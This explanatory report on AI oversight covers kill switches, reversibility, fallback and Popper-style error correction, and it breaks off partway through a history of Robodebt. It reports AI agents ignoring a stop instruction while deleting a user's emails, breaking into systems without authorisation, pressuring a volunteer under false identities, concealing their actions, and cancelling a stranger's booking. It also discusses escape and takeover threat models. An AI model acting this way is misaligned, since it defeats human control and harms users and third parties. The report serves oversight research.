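# Reversibility, kill switches and the return to human authority in AI oversight

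## What do reversibility, kill switch and fallback mean?

Organisations increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions and act on them by changing files, booking appointments, approving refunds and paying bills. Some of those decisions will be wrong. AI oversight covers how people notice these errors, stop the system and correct what it did. One school of thought holds that this ability to correct errors matters more than the quality of any single decision.

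In this report, a kill switch is the technical means and the procedure by which people can stop an AI system without its cooperation. Public debate usually reduces the subject to the "kill switch", a phrase that suggests one red button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study that covers systems from escalators to AI, argues that a button is only a device and that stopping also requires someone with the authority to stop, evidence that justifies it and a plan for when stopping fails.

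The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and accounts that they use to carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents differ from chatbots by working in a loop. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

### One agency, four acts

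Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 claims a day and issue the payments. The rules on housing costs change, and the agent misreads the new rule and starts wrongly refusing 2% of claims, or 200 a day. Nobody notices for ten working days, and by then 2,000 people have gone without money the agency owed them.

A caseworker who takes a complaint from one of them can *override* the refusal. To override is to replace or cancel one output of a system while the system keeps running. She approves the claim and the man gets his money. The other 1,999 refusals stand, and the agent will add 200 more tomorrow. (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "override" more widely, for replacing whole systems as well as their outputs. The narrower sense keeps overriding apart from stopping.)

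Her manager can order a *stop*, which means any halt of a running system, from limiting one function to full shutdown. The agency could let the agent keep approving claims but send every refusal to a person, or it could shut the agent down completely. Either option would prevent tomorrow's 200 wrongful refusals. But a stop does not pay the people whose claims were already wrongly refused, and it leaves the agent's accounts and mandate in place, so someone can restart it the next morning.

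*Withdrawing its authority* permanently ends the agent's entitlement to act for the agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates this from the removal of technical access. At common law, a principal (the party on whose behalf an agent acts) ends the relationship by revocation. In the scheme the paper proposes, revocation also invalidates every credential derived from the original grant, including those of sub-agents, the other agents to which an agent delegates parts of its work. Without this link, an agent can keep making payments after the director signs an order ending its mandate, because no engineer has cancelled its keys. Cancelling the keys while the mandate stands is not enough either, since a colleague can issue new ones.

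The remaining task is *repair*. The agency has to find 2,000 wrong refusals among 100,000 decisions, pay the arrears, and deal with whatever the missing money caused, such as rent debts and loans. Switching the system off does not by itself help the people it has already harmed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about far larger dangers, where switching off the original system may help but still fail to reverse the consequences, because other people and systems have already acted on its output.

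### Reversibility is a matter of degree

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a decision and its effects, measured by the cost and time of undoing them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint on the actions of AI agents, sets three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person undoing the change must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

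Suppose the agent refuses a claim at 10.00 and a caseworker spots the mistake at 10.05. The claim's earlier status is on file, she has permission to reset it, and no letter has gone out, so she can undo the decision in minutes, before it affects the claimant. If nobody spots the mistake until the evening, the claimant may already have read the letter and borrowed money at a high rate. The database entry is still as easy to reset, but resetting it no longer restores his position, and the agency can only compensate him. The reversibility of a decision therefore depends on when someone tries to reverse it, and usually declines as other people respond to the decision.

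*Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to roll back their work in ordinary applications, draws a similar line between actions that someone can counterbalance and actions beyond repair. It puts a mistaken notification in the first group, because a cancellation message can follow it, and a completed financial settlement in the second. A payee can send money back, but that is a new transaction and depends on the payee, who may have spent it. Disclosure is more clearly irreversible. If the agent emails a claimant's medical file to a stranger, restoring a backup won't remove what the stranger has learned.

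Restoring an old copy can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi ran 48 trials of three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file, testing each on four files in four scenarios. When someone else had worked on the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy recovered the original text but erased that person's work. A method that merged the versions preserved later changes made in separate paragraphs but left overlapping changes for someone to sort out. Similarly, if the benefits agency restored its database to the state before the rule change, it would erase 98,000 correct decisions along with 2,000 wrong ones.

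The same preprint grades 536 tools that agents can call on a five-step scale, from read-only calls to disclosures and other actions classed as unrecoverable. Of the 203 tools graded above read-only, 115 have the highest grade. These grades are drafts and not very reliable. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 higher. An action's grade depends a good deal on what the grader assumes about who is watching and who can help.

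Repair took years in a real case at a benefits agency. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt. The Conversation recounts that an automated method unlawfully apportioned tax-office income records and produced erroneous welfare debts. The method was a crude calculation and involved no AI agent. RNZ (2025) reports that the scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people for false debts until a court ruled it illegal. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, most refunds went out in late 2020, and payments in lieu of interest followed in September 2022. The claimants went back to court after a royal commission uncovered new facts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Claimants who chose an individual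 assessment can expect their money from mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Some of the harm will never be repaired. The royal commission found, as RNZ reports, that Robodebt caused multiple suicides.

A software agent keeps its own record, which is easy to mistake for the state of the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has accumulated and the changes it has made outside itself, which roll back quite differently. An engineer can delete the misread housing rule from the agent's memory in a second, but all 2,000 refusals remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still. In the vast majority of the systems surveyed, if an agent had acted irreversibly on a bad record, there was no bounded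 set of decisions for anyone to repair.

### The parts of a deployed agent

Where people can interrupt an agent depends on how it is built. Four parts matter for that.

- The **model** takes in text and produces text. It consists of *weights*, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy of them can run it.
- The **program** carries out the model's requests. Engineers call it the harness, which Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. In practice it is often several programs working together.
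- The **credentials** are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account or a service.
- The **data centre** houses the computers on which the model runs. It often belongs to a different company from the one that uses the agent.

A single payment passes through all of them. The agency's program sends the text of a claim to the model in the data centre. The model returns text that includes a request to pay the claimant £312. The program checks that its settings permit the payment, then presents the agency's credential to the bank, which moves the money. The program then reports the result to the model, which goes on to the next step.

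A model's request has no effect outside the computer until a program acts on it. Perez concludes that this is true even of output in which a model resists its own shutdown. Because the program is conventional software, someone can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

A widely told incident shows what can happen when people try to stop an agent by messaging the model instead. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that draws on her account, relates that the agent began deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop from her phone. She had to run to the computer that hosted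 it. Her message was more text for the model to process, so its success depended on the model's *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A kill switch has to work even when a model lacks that disposition.

Perez's point holds only while people still control the program and the credentials. An agent that has obtained other keys, or started other agents elsewhere, is no longer confined to the program its operators can reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the assumptions behind "just switch it off": that people recognise the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard.

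### Three conditions of a working switch

A switch is of use only if it functions, if someone will use it, and if something can take over afterwards.

To work, a kill switch has to bring the system into a *safe state*, in which the stopped system and everything that depends on it do no further harm. An agency can easily halt the benefits agent, but if the agent has already sent 6,000 of the day's 10,000 payments, with no reliable record of which ones, a restart will pay some people twice and others not at all. Such faults stay hidden until someone presses the switch, so engineers look for them with a *proof test*, a periodic exercise of a safety device to find hidden failures. For example, an agency that cancels the agent's bank key in a rehearsal may discover a second key that still works.

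Having a kill switch does not ensure that someone will use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. Anyone there was allowed to press it, and the danger was in plain view. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

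An AI system does not necessarily have either. *Stopping authority* is the recognised power to order a stop, with its conditions and limits. A *trigger* is the evidence or measured condition that justifies a stop or automatically causes one. In the agency, it might be a refusal rate that jumps by two percentage points overnight. A *missed stop* is a failure to stop when needed, as on the escalator, and a *false stop* is an unnecessary stop. The relative costs of these errors set the *stopping threshold*, the probability of danger above which stopping is expected to cost less than carrying on. If a day's stop costs the agency £100,000, and letting a real fault run for that day would cost £2 million, the threshold is one in twenty, so stopping is justified long before a manager is sure there is a fault.

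The *fallback* is what takes over the work after a stop, whether people, simpler software or an earlier model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions moving a task such as driving to specialised risk-mitigating systems after a shutdown. For the agency, whether the fallback works depends mostly on how many caseworkers it has kept. If a caseworker can decide 25 claims a day, the agency needs 400 caseworkers to replace the agent. If it has kept 100, it falls behind by 7,500 claims every day, and after a five-day working week 37,500 households are waiting.

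These conditions depend on one another. Without a fallback, the manager who knows about those households has a strong reason not to use the switch, however well it works, so the system may keep running when it should be stopped.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

In 2026, AI agents began to act on real systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while being tested. In September, it became known that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have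 No Hacker* reports that in one run an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, and he refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figure does not predict how often commercial products take unauthorised actions.

Governments were also getting involved in how AI systems are stopped. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. In June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users.

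Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts. It found 698 incidents in which deployed systems acted against their users' intentions or concealed what they had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while general online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing attention probably does not explain the whole increase. However, people choose which transcripts to share, and the count cannot show how often such incidents occur across all use.

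In one case from the same article, a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, which the gym's software let anyone do. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. A kill switch would not have helped him, because the agent had finished before he knew it had started.

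## Why might the capacity to correct decisions matter more than their quality?

The argument that being able to correct decisions matters more than making good ones comes from political philosophy. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, made it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which attacks theories of government that he traced back to Plato.

### Popper's change of question

Plato thought the basic problem of politics was who should rule. Popper thought this question was unhelpful because almost everyone will answer "the best" or "the wisest", which gives no guidance for when rulers turn out to be neither. Even people who accept Plato's question admit that this happens, and Popper wanted political thought to start from that possibility. He asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

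He also objected on logical grounds that any theory that gives someone unchecked power can undermine itself. If the majority is sovereign, it may vote for a tyrant, and a believer in majority rule must then both oppose the tyrant and accept him. Rule by the wisest has the same flaw, since the wisest man may decide that someone else should rule. Popper avoided this paradox by not basing democracy on anyone's right to rule. He called a government a democracy if the ruled can dismiss it without bloodshed, for instance through elections, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by revolution, which usually means not at all.

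This argument assumes very little about the quality of decisions. Popper doesn't expect a democracy to choose better policies than a benevolent tyrant would. He would still rather live with a bad democratic policy that people can work peacefully to change than under a tyrant, however wise. In *From the archives*, which restates the theory for The Economist, Popper (1988) does not even claim that majority votes are usually right. He also objects to dictatorship for a reason unrelated to its mistakes, which is that even a kind dictator takes away everyone else's responsibility.

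David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, connects this with Popper's account of science, in which researchers make progress by finding and eliminating errors. The Thousand Nations blog post *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011) quotes the passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch would judge a political system by its ability to remove bad leaders and policies, not by any "prophetic ability" to pick good ones. This takes more than a right to vote governments out, because people must also be able to detect that a policy is bad, persuade others that it is, and then get rid of it.

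The blog itself comments that democracies are very good at removing leaders and terrible at removing policies. That worry seems fair, as a new government often inherits thousands of rules that it never looks at. Kuypers makes the related point in a newsletter essay that a peaceful removal can still be slow or wasteful, so he proposes that good political systems minimise the time and resources needed to replace bad decision-makers. With that amendment, Popper's test comes close to a test of reversibility, measured by the time and resources a reversal takes. The test applies to a benefits agency and its software in the same way.

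### How long errors last

Popper offered no numbers, but a simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that each error does harm at a steady rate until someone corrects it. Then:

harm = number of errors × harm per error per year × years until correction

Take two systems that each make 1,000 decisions a year, where every error costs 10 units a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
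| Error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Errors in a year's decisions | 10 | 50 |
| Years until correction | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total harm | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 10 × 0.5 = 250 |

B makes five times as many errors as A but does a quarter of the harm. The two break even when B's error rate reaches 20%, where its 200 errors bring its total harm to 1,000, the same as A's. That is twenty times A's error rate, because B corrects errors twenty times as fast. In general, a system that corrects errors n times as fast as its rival can make up to n times as many without doing more harm.

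Correcting decisions also takes staff time. If each correction took 15 units, B's 50 corrections would take 750 and A's ten would take 150, reducing B's advantage from 750 units to 150.

However, the model understates the case for speed in one respect. It treats the number of errors as fixed, but faulty software repeats its error until someone steps in. The benefits agent that misreads a housing rule wrongly refuses 200 claims each working day. By the end of the tenth day, the first day's claimants have waited ten days and the last day's have waited one, for a total of 11,000 days. After twenty days, the total is 42,000. Doubling the delay almost quadruples the harm because twice as many people have waited nearly twice as long on average.

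### The reply from epistemic democrats

Some political philosophers think Popper concedes too much. Epistemic democrats hold that democracy owes at least part of its authority to its tendency to reach good decisions. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a fair procedure is not enough, since tossing a coin is also fair. The procedure must also do better than chance, in a way that all reasonable points of view can accept. Hélène Landemore goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that a large group is more likely to get the answer right than a few experts because its members think about the problem in more varied ways. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, also justifies a political system by its tendency to make good decisions, and so favours systems that improve the knowledge and moral motivation of those who decide.

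The coin example is also a problem for Popper. A country could choose its government by lot every year, and nobody would need violence to remove it. Yet few people would want to live there, so the ability to remove a government can't be the only thing that matters.

A deeper problem is that a correction is itself a decision. If a panel reviewed all 1,000 of B's decisions by tossing a coin and reversed those that came up tails, on average it would correct 25 of the 50 errors and overturn 475 of the 950 correct decisions. The capacity to correct is therefore only as good as the reviewers' judgement, and relying on it moves the need for quality from the first decision to the review.

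Popper gives two useful answers. The first is that it is easier to judge a policy after living with it than to choose it beforehand. In the Economist article he quotes Pericles, who held that only a few may originate a policy but all can judge it. Popper admits that voters often misjudge, but thinks that people who have felt a government's effects are at least somewhat qualified to judge it. The same is plausibly true of benefits claims. Working out someone's entitlement under a new housing rule takes expertise, but a claimant who can't pay his rent knows that something has gone wrong, even if he can't say which rule the agent misread.

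His other answer, given to Der Spiegel (1987), is that a government that can lose office has a strong incentive to act well. If so, the power to remove rulers improves their decisions even in years when nobody uses it. It is less clear that this applies to software, which does not fear being replaced, though the same incentive might apply to the company that supplies it and would lose the contract.

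So the epistemic democrats are right that quality matters, and a 5% error rate is still worse than 1% if everything else is equal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether effort does more good in improving decisions or in correcting them. That depends on whether mistakes in a given kind of decision are easier to recognise afterwards than to avoid.

### What the right to leave is worth

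Economists can put a value on the ability to change course. Suppose an agency can adopt a new system, but only permanently. With probability 0.6 the system works and the agency gains 100; otherwise it loses 120. The expected value of adopting is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so it is barely worthwhile.

Now suppose the agency can leave as soon as the system proves a failure, which limits the loss to 20. The expected value rises to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. The agency should therefore be willing to pay up to 40 to have the right to leave in its contract. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) lists a right of this sort, to abandon a project at a fixed price, among the standard kinds of option.

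With the same numbers, better quality alone would have to raise the permanent system's chance of working from 60% to 78% to make it worth 52. A system with an exit would match the value of the original permanent system with only a 27% chance of working.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. Development is final, but preservation leaves both choices open, so a decision-maker who expects to learn more should give preservation some extra value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance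 to learn are all present.

Suppose that a neighbouring agency will try the system this year and publish the results. If the first agency waits, it can adopt the system only if it works, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Committing today is worth 12, so the quasi-option value is 48. That is 8 more than the right to leave is worth, because an agency that adopts now and can leave still loses 20 in the four cases out of ten where the system fails. But waiting also brings losses, such as another year of slow decisions. If those exceed 8, the agency does better to start now, provided that it can leave.

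The comparison also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But the agency may have no neighbour running a trial. If it can find out only by running the system on its own claims, it learns nothing by waiting a year and still faces the same gamble worth 12. A reversible trial is then better than either waiting or committing. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping AI systems revocable, since much of what can go wrong with them shows up only in use.

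However, an exit clause doesn't make the whole choice reversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when someone invests in equipment with only one use, and gives fishing fleets as the usual example. An agency that dismisses most of its caseworkers to pay for an AI agent has made this kind of commitment, even if the software contract is month to month.

### Harm that is immediate and permanent

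In the model, harm builds up slowly, which gives correction time to work, but some errors do all their damage at once. If an agent emails a claimant's medical file to a stranger, it makes little difference whether the agency notices in an hour or a year.

The result can change if each error also does a fixed amount of immediate harm. If that amount is 50 units, in addition to the 10 a year until correction, A's ten errors do 10 × (50 + 100) = 1,500 units of harm and B's fifty do 50 × (50 + 5) = 2,750. B, the less accurate system, now does much more harm even though it corrects its errors faster. This happens whenever the immediate harm exceeds 18.75 units per error, which is less than two years' worth of the ongoing harm, so quality can matter more than correction even when no error is catastrophic.

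People may also refuse to count some losses in units at all. Sunstein separates two meanings of "irreversible" that environmental debates tend to confuse. One concerns flexibility and leads to the option values above. The other concerns things that are qualitatively distinctive, such as an extinct species. He does not think such things are infinitely valuable, but he thinks people misdescribe them if they treat them as just more of an ordinary good. This second meaning gives no formula for how much to spend on prevention. A death caused by a wrong refusal is a loss of this kind, and paying the arrears to the family does not correct it.

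Popper's 1988 question, how to get rid of bad rulers without violence, does not cover an error that is over in a second, because removal comes too late. His 1945 question, how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, does cover it, because one can also limit damage by narrowing what a ruler may do while in office. For an AI agent, that would mean denying it the power to email medical files.

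Even Deutsch, who is generally keen to let research proceed, accepts something like this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would be reasonable to halt experiments that make pathogens more dangerous until laboratories are secure. Deutsch agreed in principle, and saw it as a matter of scheduling the work on containment first. But he was suspicious of making every laboratory stop and meet one criterion, because he doubted that the halt would be necessary or the criterion suitable.

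### Errors that nobody detects

An error that nobody notices lasts as long as it would in a system with no means of correction. Suppose B's reviewers find only some of its errors, and the rest persist for ten years as they do in A. If they find 90%, B's total harm is 725, which is still lower than A's. If they find 80%, it rises to 1,200, which is higher than A's. The reviewers must find about 84% of errors for B to match A, which is a demanding standard for any complaints procedure.

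Complaints also reveal some errors more than others. A claimant whom the agent wrongly refuses has good reason to object, but one whom it wrongly pays probably won't. An agency that relies on complaints may correct wrongful refusals within weeks but keep making overpayments for years, while believing that its correction process works well. People who don't know they were entitled to anything won't complain either, and public schemes have gone uncorrected for years even when many of the victims complained.

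Detecting an error is not enough if nobody can tell who made it. Popper argued for something close to a two-party system because partners in a coalition can blame each other, and voters end up holding nobody responsible. Deutsch similarly thinks that checks and balances in the United States dissipate responsibility. Patel gave him the example of a president's plan for a border wall, which Congress opposed, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. Deutsch called this a big defect but did not accept that giving the president more power would fix it. He said that no country perfectly meets Popper's criterion.

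Dividing power limits the damage one person can do, but it also makes it harder to tell who should correct a mistake. If an agency, a software supplier and a model developer can each say the others are responsible, a claimant may wait a long time for a correction even after all three agree that refusing the claim was wrong.

### Reversal by the wrong people

The power to reverse bad decisions can also be used to reverse good ones. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* asks what happens in politics if the people removed from office are the ones who believe in democracy. Their removal passes Popper's test because no blood is shed, but if their successors abolish elections, it may be impossible to pass the test again.

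Popper wrote that a majority vote to destroy democratic institutions would show only that no foolproof safeguard against tyranny exists, and that it need not weaken anyone's decision to resist. *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, a web page that reproduces some of his notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, includes the parenthesis "No infallible means exist." Popper relied partly on people to protect institutions. The book compares institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design.

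In the model, a few wrongful reversals can erase B's advantage over A, which is 750 units. If B's reviewers wrongly overturn eight of its 950 correct decisions, and each mistake lasts ten years, the added harm is 800 units, even though the reviewers leave more than 99% of the correct decisions in place. If a second review undoes the wrongful reversals within half a year, the added harm is only 40 units.

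### Promises that work because they are binding

The objections so far concern corrections that come too late, are never made, or go wrong. But the power to revise decisions can leave people worse off even when every revision is sensible at the time. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument about economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses are up, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences.

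To use invented figures, suppose that living on the flood plain is worth 30 to the residents, flood damage would cost them 100, and a dam would cost the government 60. Once the houses exist, the government is right to build the dam, since 60 is less than 100. But society has then spent 60 to obtain 30. If the government could commit in advance to not building the dam, the residents would expect to lose 70 by building houses there and would stay away. The government's freedom to correct its policy has therefore cost society 30, although the government made no mistake at any point.

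The same is true, less dramatically, of ordinary decisions that people rely on. A family can sign a lease based on a housing award only if it trusts the agency not to withdraw the award next month. If every decision remained open to revision indefinitely, fewer errors would survive, but nobody could plan around the correct decisions. Deadlines for appeals are a compromise that lets some errors stand so that people can treat the other decisions as settled.

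Popper says that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. Everything else is open to revision, but the power to revise must be protected from whoever currently holds it. An organisation that wants to keep its AI systems correctable must likewise make it hard for a manager under pressure to sign away the right to switch suppliers or stop the system.

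### Refraining can be irreversible too

A rule that people should avoid anything they can't undo is close to some versions of the precautionary principle. In the wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle is that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein (2003) objects that the principle, taken at full strength, "leads in no direction at all". Acting, not acting and every step in between carry risks, so it forbids all of them. He argues that it seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the others.

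In his later essay on irreversible harm, Sunstein argues that a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska is also an irreversible loss, because the oil won't be available in years when it otherwise would have been. Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. The important question is which choice leaves more room to change course later, and the answer isn't always the one that looks like doing nothing. Sunstein thinks it might be best to take precautions against climate change now to keep options open for future generations, since some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

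Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the sensible core of the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A premium is a limited sum, worth paying only if new information is actually coming. If the benefits agency leaves 10,000 claims a day undecided until it is certain that its agent makes no mistakes, it will avoid some wrongful refusals, but some people will lose their homes while they wait. The agency's threshold for stopping the agent has to account for both effects.

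### When the claim holds

The claim is convincing for decisions that do harm gradually and whose errors are found soon enough for someone with sound judgement to correct most of them. Under those conditions, halving the time to correction does as much good as halving the error rate, and is often easier. Faster correction also protects against faults that nobody foresaw, which a high test score does not. Many of a benefits agency's decisions meet these conditions. A late payment does more harm each week, the claimant notices, and a caseworker can check the file.

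For other decisions, getting it right the first time matters more than any later remedy, because the harm is instant or hidden or because people need to rely on the decision not changing. The same system often handles both kinds of decision, so it makes little sense to ask whether an AI agent as a whole is reversible enough. The agency could let the agent approve claims subject to review but bar it from sending out medical records.

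B's advantage also depends on the corrections being made. System B was better than A only because its errors lasted half a year. If the agency adopts B because its errors can be corrected quickly, and the reviewers then fall behind or lose the authority to overrule it, B's fifty errors will also last ten years. The harm will then be 5,000, five times that of the system it replaced.

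## How can authority given to an AI system be kept revocable?

Dropping an AI system tends to get harder every year, although organisations usually adopt one expecting that they can drop it later if it disappoints. The benefits agency could end its agent's mandate in an afternoon during the first month, but after three years it might not have the staff, records or money to do so.

### Collingridge's dilemma

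David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, the technology has become part of how they live and work, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

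Collingridge preferred decisions that would be cheap to reverse, and did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Suppose the agent does £100,000 more harm a month than the caseworkers it replaced. If going back to caseworkers costs £50,000 in the first month, it pays for itself in about two weeks. After three years, with offices closed and a contract to break, going back might cost £3 million and take two and a half years to pay off. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years would then have little reason to act, even though the monthly harm is the same.

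The technologies that worried Collingridge most, such as nuclear power, had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. An agent that an agency rents by the month has few of these features, at least from the agency's side. But the supplier may replace the underlying model every few months, and each new one may behave differently. The agency may then have an agent that is hard to control and whose effects are still unknown, whereas Collingridge thought control became difficult as the effects became known. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, had already questioned his assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, criticise the EU's AI Act on related grounds. It is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after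 deployment, which they doubt is true of agents.

### How dependence builds up

Contracts and data formats are the most familiar source of dependence. If the supplier stores case histories in its own format, the agency must convert millions of records before anyone else can use them. Staff will also have written hundreds of instructions for one model that may not work with another. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, could have caused the shortfalls for which branch managers had gone to prison. Years later the Post Office was still running Horizon, having tried and failed to replace it.

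An organisation also rearranges its work around a new system. Canada's federal government cut hundreds of pay advisers before it moved its staff to a payroll system called Phoenix in 2016. Phoenix then paid tens of thousands of people wrongly, and the government had no working alternative to return to. Losing the advisers' skills matters as much as having fewer advisers.

Both outside suppliers and the agencies that use a system can come to profit from it. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, found that agencies used "business cases" in which the proceeds of wrongly paid benefits counted in favour of enforcement. This gave officials an incentive to look for more fraud, even where none existed. Collingridge expected experts to resist correction too, because they often work for the organisations that have invested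 in the technology they advise on.

Correcting a decision also depends on records. To reopen a refusal, the agency needs the claim as it stood on the day of the refusal, the text of the rule the agent had, the model version and the letter the agent sent. If the agency deletes its logs after 90 days or the supplier retires the model, nobody may be able to find out why the agent refused. The claimant may then have to prove the case from their own records. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people could face questions about wages they earned years earlier.

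Publishing a model's weights is the only one of these steps that nobody can reverse. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not reach the copies that people had already downloaded. A developer therefore cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Published weights do make it easier for the agency to leave a supplier, because a supplier that fails or raises its prices cannot take the model away.

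### Could a whole society lose the ability to correct course?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar pressures could take control away from humanity as a whole, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper claims that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, perhaps more importantly, because these systems cannot run without people. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and so has to keep enough of them content.

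If AI systems do most of the work, this second protection weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with *rentier states*, which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and one with automated police would have less reason to fear them.

Each step towards this outcome makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. People stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes it more necessary to hand those jobs over. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, they can pay their rent but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The paper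 concludes that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He thinks conflict over AI could slow, reverse or split its progress, and that people may react to what they expect well before it happens.

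Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, replying that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, and that states could use AI to forestall protest. This seems a stronger reply for the late stages than for the early ones, when people still have votes, wages and the option to strike. Another reasonable objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would protect those users' interests. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designer's intentions is not enough, because the competitive pressures remain. An AI system that faithfully serves a firm, for example, still works for that firm's advantage.

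The argument works better as an account of incentives than as a forecast, since it includes no estimate of how quickly influence would be lost or at what point resistance would fail. Two recent public schemes offer some evidence on a smaller scale, as the error in each continued for years despite people's objections.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt calculated debts by income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they truthfully reported no income.

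The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", as the legal magazine LSJ reports. The Royal Commission later found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. A January 2015 brief to the human services minister also mentioned that the law might have to change.

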